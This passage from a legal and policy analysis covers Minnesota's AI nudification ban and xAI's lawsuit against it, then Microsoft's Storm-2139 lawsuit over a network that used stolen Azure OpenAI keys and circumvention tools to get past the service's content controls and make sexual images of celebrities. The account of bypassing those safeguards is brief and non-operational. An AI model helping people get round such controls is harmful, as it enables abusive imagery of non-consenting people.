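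xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes without consent. Its objection is that the law reaches much further, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office summarises the company's case. The law has no exceptions for political, artistic, medical or journalistic images, or for adults who agree to have their picture altered. It also penalises a company regardless of fault, even one that forbids nudification and enforces its rules. xAI argues that existing laws, including the TAKE IT DOWN Act, already address the harm while restricting less speech.

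Minnesota's main reply is that the law regulates conduct rather than speech. It argues that Grok Imagine is a product, that its users do the speaking, and that the state is merely banning a feature xAI can switch off. The distinction matters because courts apply a much stricter test to laws that restrict speech for its content, requiring them to be the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest. Minnesota argues that its ban would pass even that test, since the injury occurs when the tool makes the image and every alternative acts too late. A removal law helps only after someone has seen the image, and a criminal law helps only if the police can identify a culprit within their reach.

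The argument about timing is persuasive, but the claim that the law has nothing to do with content is less so, because a court would have to look at the picture to know whether the law had been broken. The state's examples also suggest that the ban is broad. Its lawyers accept that the ban covers an AI edit that puts a fully clothed person into a Speedo. They suggest that a satirist who wants a picture of a shirtless politician use Photoshop, though they also argue that the ban doesn't cover obvious parody because nobody would take it for real.

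Some critics of the law have no sympathy for xAI. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemned nudification apps but called the ban "ridiculously overbroad". He compared the ban with Minnesota's earlier law against spreading real intimate images, which the state's supreme court upheld in 2020. That law survived the strict test because it had seven exemptions and applied only to people who intentionally shared private images without consent. The new law lacks most of those limits.

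On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law while the case proceeds, because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026).

On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts are reluctant to suspend laws, so the judges probably thought xAI had a serious case, but they have not ruled that the ban is unconstitutional.

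### How Microsoft's proposals compare

The DEFIANCE Act would create the private right of action that Microsoft called necessary in 2024, and it targets individuals rather than AI services. This fits the company's proposals, but Microsoft's praise for an earlier bill is not an endorsement of this one. For robocalls with AI-generated voices, however, Microsoft wanted regulators and attorneys general, rather than private plaintiffs, to enforce the rules, because class actions could produce "conflicting or extreme outcomes".

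Minnesota's ban is less consistent with what Microsoft sought, because Microsoft wanted an exemption for good-faith efforts. If xAI is right that the ban applies regardless of fault, a careful company could owe $500,000 for an image that got past its filters. Microsoft has reason to worry about this after its experience with Designer.

Congress could also settle the matter by overriding state laws (preemption). Microsoft wanted a federal fraud statute that left states free to add their own protections. The DEFIANCE Act similarly preserves state laws that protect victims at least as well as it does. Microsoft's fraud proposal doesn't show that it wants states to be free to regulate AI tools, because a fraud law applies to the scammer, whereas a law like Minnesota's could require Microsoft to change its own products state by state.

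## The Storm-2139 lawsuit and the case for pairing lawsuits with new laws

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people over the abuse of its AI image service. The first TAKE IT DOWN bill was then before the House, which never voted on it. Microsoft relied on laws against hacking, fraud and trademark misuse, none of which Congress wrote to address deepfakes. Microsoft calls the network Storm-2139 or FizzDogg. It has presented the case as half of a strategy in which companies sue abusers and governments pass new criminal laws.

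### How a Digital Crimes Unit lawsuit works

The DCU often starts a case without knowing who is responsible. US courts allow a plaintiff to sue unnamed "John Does" whom it hopes to identify later. Microsoft can file under seal, so that the defendants get no warning, and ask for a temporary restraining order, which a judge can grant before hearing from the other side. These orders typically target web addresses, because the companies that manage the addresses are much easier to find than the people who rent them. Internet Cases' *Computer Crime* describes a 2026 case over fraudulent software certificates in which the court told a domain registrar to bar access to a web address.

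Once the court unseals the case, Microsoft has to notify the defendants, which it can do online. Anyone who ignores the notice risks losing by default, as Microsoft warned five unnamed defendants in a malware case in June 2026. *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 1-18* (2014) was heard in the same U.S. District Court in Virginia as the Storm-2139 suit. The judge entered a default judgment against Dmitry Chupakhin and told Microsoft to send the resulting injunction to the domain providers. Such a judgment may never produce any money if the defendant is abroad, but it can give Microsoft lasting control of the domains.

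The lawsuit also helps Microsoft investigate. A seized website can yield evidence about its operators, and a court can make other companies hand over records. Microsoft can then replace the John Does in its complaint with real names and refer the suspects to the police.

### From stolen keys to named defendants

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using customers' access keys to make prohibited images with its Azure OpenAI Service, which lets businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants stole the keys from several customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They allegedly built software that used the stolen access and sold it to others. The network produced thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities, and ran down the balances of the customers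 whose keys it used.

Microsoft filed the case on December 19, 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). It chose federal court in Virginia partly because the network used a .org and a .net address, and the organisations that run .org and .net are in Reston. The network also stored images on a server in the state. The court could therefore act on the addresses and the server even though most of the suspects appeared to live overseas.

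The judge let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation, and the filings became public on January 10, 2025. Steven Masada, assistant general counsel of the DCU, announced the case in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*. He wrote that the seizure would help Microsoft collect evidence about the people behind the network, work out how they made money, and disrupt any other infrastructure it found.

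On February 27, Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. No court is known to have ruled on whether the allegations against them are true. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divided the network into creators who developed the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images.

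Microsoft had also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI tools used in celebrity deepfake scheme* reported that it withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. Microsoft dropped its claims against the Illinois suspect so that a civil case would not complicate a criminal one, but it kept the right to refile them. It therefore dropped claims where a US prosecution looked most feasible and continued its case against people whom US police would struggle to arrest.

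### The legal claims

The amended complaint makes seven claims. Besides the four named people, it covers a suspect in Austria (Doe 3) and seven users (Does 4–10). Microsoft accuses Does 4–7 of making sexual images of celebrities. The other three users allegedly used the stolen access but do not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's rules.

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Defendants |
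|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | They accessed Microsoft's computers without authorisation | All except Yuen |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, circumvention | They got around the controls on Microsoft's copyrighted software | All except Yuen |
| Digital Millennium Copyright Act, trafficking | They made or supplied tools for getting around those controls | The four named people and Doe 3 |
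| Lanham Act, the federal trademark law | They made or distributed images with embedded data naming Microsoft as the source | All except Yuen and Does 8–10 |
| RICO, the federal racketeering law | They ran an enterprise that committed wire fraud and fraud with stolen credentials | The four named people and Does 3–7 |
| Trespass to chattels, under Virginia law | They interfered with Microsoft's computers | All except Yuen |
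| Tortious interference, under Virginia law | They disrupted Microsoft's contracts by draining customers' accounts | All except Yuen |

Microsoft is the injured party in all seven claims, sometimes along with its customers. The people in the images are not plaintiffs, and no claim concerns their privacy. The sexual images matter legally because they broke Microsoft's terms of use and could damage its brand.

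The money would also go to Microsoft. It asked for damages and the defendants' profits, as well as orders to stop the abuse and secure the network's infrastructure. Under each of the two copyright claims, it could seek $200 to $2,500 per violation, and it alleged at least 2,500 violations. That comes to $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim, though collecting it from defendants in Iran or Vietnam would be difficult.

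### Where the case stands

As of early December 2026, no arrest, conviction or final judgment in the Storm-2139 case is publicly known. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, the DCU's list of its major cases, describes the court order and the seizure in this case but no arrests or judgment.

This omission is informative because Microsoft reports such results elsewhere on the list. Investigations into RaccoonO365, a service that sold kits for stealing Microsoft passwords, led to arrests in Nigeria three months after the DCU seized its domains. In February 2026, an Egyptian court sentenced Abanoub Nady and other members of the group behind Fake ONNX, a similar service, to two to three years in prison. Microsoft had seized that group's domains in November 2024, a month before it sued Storm-2139.

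Microsoft wrote in February 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals to US and foreign authorities. Police may still be working on them, since criminal investigations can stay secret for years.

### Microsoft's argument for doing both

No single Microsoft document sets out the case for combining lawsuits and legislation. The 2024 white paper suggested that the DCU's methods "could serve as a template for combating abusive AI-generated content". In January 2025 Masada followed the announcement of the lawsuit by calling for new laws to give the authorities the tools they need. The February post, which The Record also attributes to Masada, referred readers to the white paper's proposals for modernising criminal law.

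Brad Smith called for new laws in the white paper's foreword but did not mention the DCU or its lawsuits there. The combined argument is therefore better attributed to the company and to Masada than to Smith. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A company can sue over harm to its own services without waiting for a prosecutor or a new law.
2. A US court can cut off a network's websites even if the people running them are abroad.
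3. But a company cannot put anyone in prison, and winning a lawsuit against the abusers does not force other platforms to remove the images.
4. Governments therefore need new criminal laws that cover AI-generated abuse.

The first premise is sound, although Microsoft took nearly five months to sue after discovering the stolen keys. By its own account, it ended this use of the keys in September 2024 by cancelling and replacing them, which did not require a court. The lawsuit was meant to stop the defendants from coming back with newly stolen keys. The lawsuit was still much faster than the criminal law, which did not produce a conviction under the TAKE IT DOWN Act until April 2026.

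The second premise depends on where the infrastructure is. A Virginia court clearly has power over organisations in Virginia that manage .org and .net addresses, but it has much less over a foreign registry or a hosting company with no business in the United States.

The third premise is true, but the fourth does not follow for everyone in the network. Hacking, wire fraud and fraud with stolen credentials were already federal crimes, and Microsoft's racketeering claim relies on the last two. If the allegations are true, prosecutors could have charged the toolmakers and resellers without any new law. The gap in the law was in protecting the people in the images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act came too late for the conduct in this lawsuit. Microsoft dates that conduct from July 2024 to January 2025, and Congress cannot make an act criminal after the fact.

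The DCU's fraud cases also show how much it can do with existing law. In January 2026 it acted against RedVDS, which rented out cheap, disposable virtual computers. Criminals used them for phishing and payment scams, and used generative AI to pick targets and impersonate people. Microsoft puts the reported US losses at about $70 million since March 2025, including $7.3 million from one pharmaceutical company. The DCU seized infrastructure and took the service's marketplaces offline, working with police in the United States, Britain and Germany and with Europol, the EU's police agency. The police could help without a deepfake law because the scams were already illegal.

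In September 2026, Microsoft sued over EvilTokens, a subscription service that used AI to help criminals break into email accounts and profit from them. London's Metropolitan Police arrested two men in connection with the case the same month and released them on bail, according to Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*.

### Four people and two legal routes

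Suppose the same kind of network operated today. The toolmaker wrote the software, and the reseller charged people for access with stolen keys. One user made a realistic fake nude of an adult woman without her consent and kept it. Another made a similar image of her and posted it on social media, where it harmed her.

| Person | Microsoft's lawsuit | TAKE IT DOWN Act | What the woman gains |
|---|---|---|---|
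| Toolmaker | Covered | Not covered for making the tool | Possibly fewer new images |
| Reseller | Covered | Not covered for selling access | Possibly fewer new images |
| User who only makes the image | Covered | Not covered | Little, and she may never learn of it |
| User who publishes it | Covered for misusing the service | Covered | Removal on request, and restitution after a conviction |

The lawsuit is most useful against the toolmaker and the reseller, who can supply many users. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers alleged that one such service had more than 3,500 users. The figure is unverified, but it illustrates why shutting down a supplier could matter more than pursuing one customer. Under the Act, a prosecutor would have to show that the supplier also published or threatened to publish an image, or knowingly helped someone else do so.

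The largest gap in the TAKE IT DOWN Act is that it doesn't cover a user who makes an image but never shares it. Microsoft can sue this person for using stolen access, as it did with Does 4–7, but the woman in the image has no claim in that lawsuit. Microsoft alleges that Storm-2139's system saved copies on its own server, so other people could have had access to an image the user never shared. The DEFIANCE Act, if the House passed it, would let the woman sue the person who made the image.

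Only the publisher is clearly exposed to both the lawsuit and the Act. Microsoft can try to cut off the publisher's access to its service, while the Act lets the woman have the image removed and lets a prosecutor seek a prison sentence. Removal is the most dependable benefit for her because it doesn't require finding the publisher.

The lawsuit also depends on how the users made the images. If they had used a freely available model on their own computers, Microsoft would have had no stolen access to sue over and probably no case. The Act would apply to the publisher whichever tool made the image.

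### Did the lawsuit deter anyone?

Microsoft's evidence of deterrence comes from how people in the network's online channels reacted when the case became public. They speculated about who the John Does were and what might happen to them. Some posted what they believed was the real name of "Fiz", the alias Microsoft attributes to Yadegarnia. Microsoft's lawyers also received emails, several from suspected members, that blamed other people. One, dated the day after the unsealing, blamed "drago", the alias Microsoft attributes to Krysiak.

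This is good evidence that the lawsuit caused alarm and generated leads, but weaker evidence that people stopped abusing AI services. Microsoft selected the messages, and they cover only the first weeks. Some participants responded by publishing the lawyers' personal details and photographs, which looks more like retaliation than backing down. In the amended complaint, filed after these events, Microsoft still called the defendants a continuing threat and said they would likely resume if they obtained more stolen keys.

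A better test would be whether attempts to abuse the service fell. Microsoft has published such a figure for its case against Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. It reports that fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60% after it combined AI detection with seizing the group's infrastructure. It has not published a comparable figure for Storm-2139.

### Objections and Microsoft's replies

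A defendant in a country that will not cooperate with US courts can ignore a civil judgment. Microsoft's main response is to target infrastructure and leave arrests to the police. The Egyptian sentences show that this can work abroad, but only where local authorities are willing to prosecute. They may be less willing to prosecute over a fake nude of a foreign celebrity than over theft from businesses.

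Websites are also easy to replace, and Microsoft acknowledges that "no disruption is complete in one day". In some cases it uses a court monitor, who allows it to take down replacement sites quickly. One such arrangement, against a Chinese espionage group, began with a case in December 2021 and lasted until June 2025. Microsoft mentions no monitor for Storm-2139, so it is unclear whether anyone is watching for replacement sites under the court's order.

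Seizures can also hurt bystanders. Krebs on Security (2014) reported that Microsoft persuaded a Nevada court to give it control of nearly two dozen domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service criminals were using to run malware. The action shut down millions of websites. The Storm-2139 seizure was much narrower, with no known reports of similar damage. But the No-IP case shows the risk of letting a company take over infrastructure before the people who depend on it have had a hearing.

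Another problem is that Microsoft chooses which cases to bring and can sue only over an injury of its own. The DCU's list describes more than 20 operations from October 2017 to June 2026, and Storm-2139 is the only one that Microsoft describes as involving intimate images. If someone used an unrelated app to make a fake nude of a classmate, Microsoft would have no obvious grounds to sue, however serious the harm. The white paper's "template" can therefore work only where a company has legal grounds and the motivation to sue. Microsoft in effect addresses this limit by also arguing that public authorities should have the powers and training to take these cases.

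Finally, a lawsuit directs attention to the thieves and away from the security of the service they abused. Microsoft acknowledged in the complaint that access keys are the default way to log in to most Azure services, although its guidance recommends a stronger method for live products. It blamed the theft partly on keys that customers had left exposed. That may be fair, but a company that knows customers often mishandle keys could make the stronger method the default. Some of the defendants' code was also on GitHub, which Microsoft owns and can police without a court order.

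Masada answered that Microsoft had already revoked the network's access, introduced countermeasures and strengthened its safeguards, and would use what it learned from the investigation to improve them further. The timeline supports part of this, since Microsoft replaced the stolen keys months before it sued. But the company has not published enough about the new safeguards for outsiders to judge whether the same scheme would fail today.
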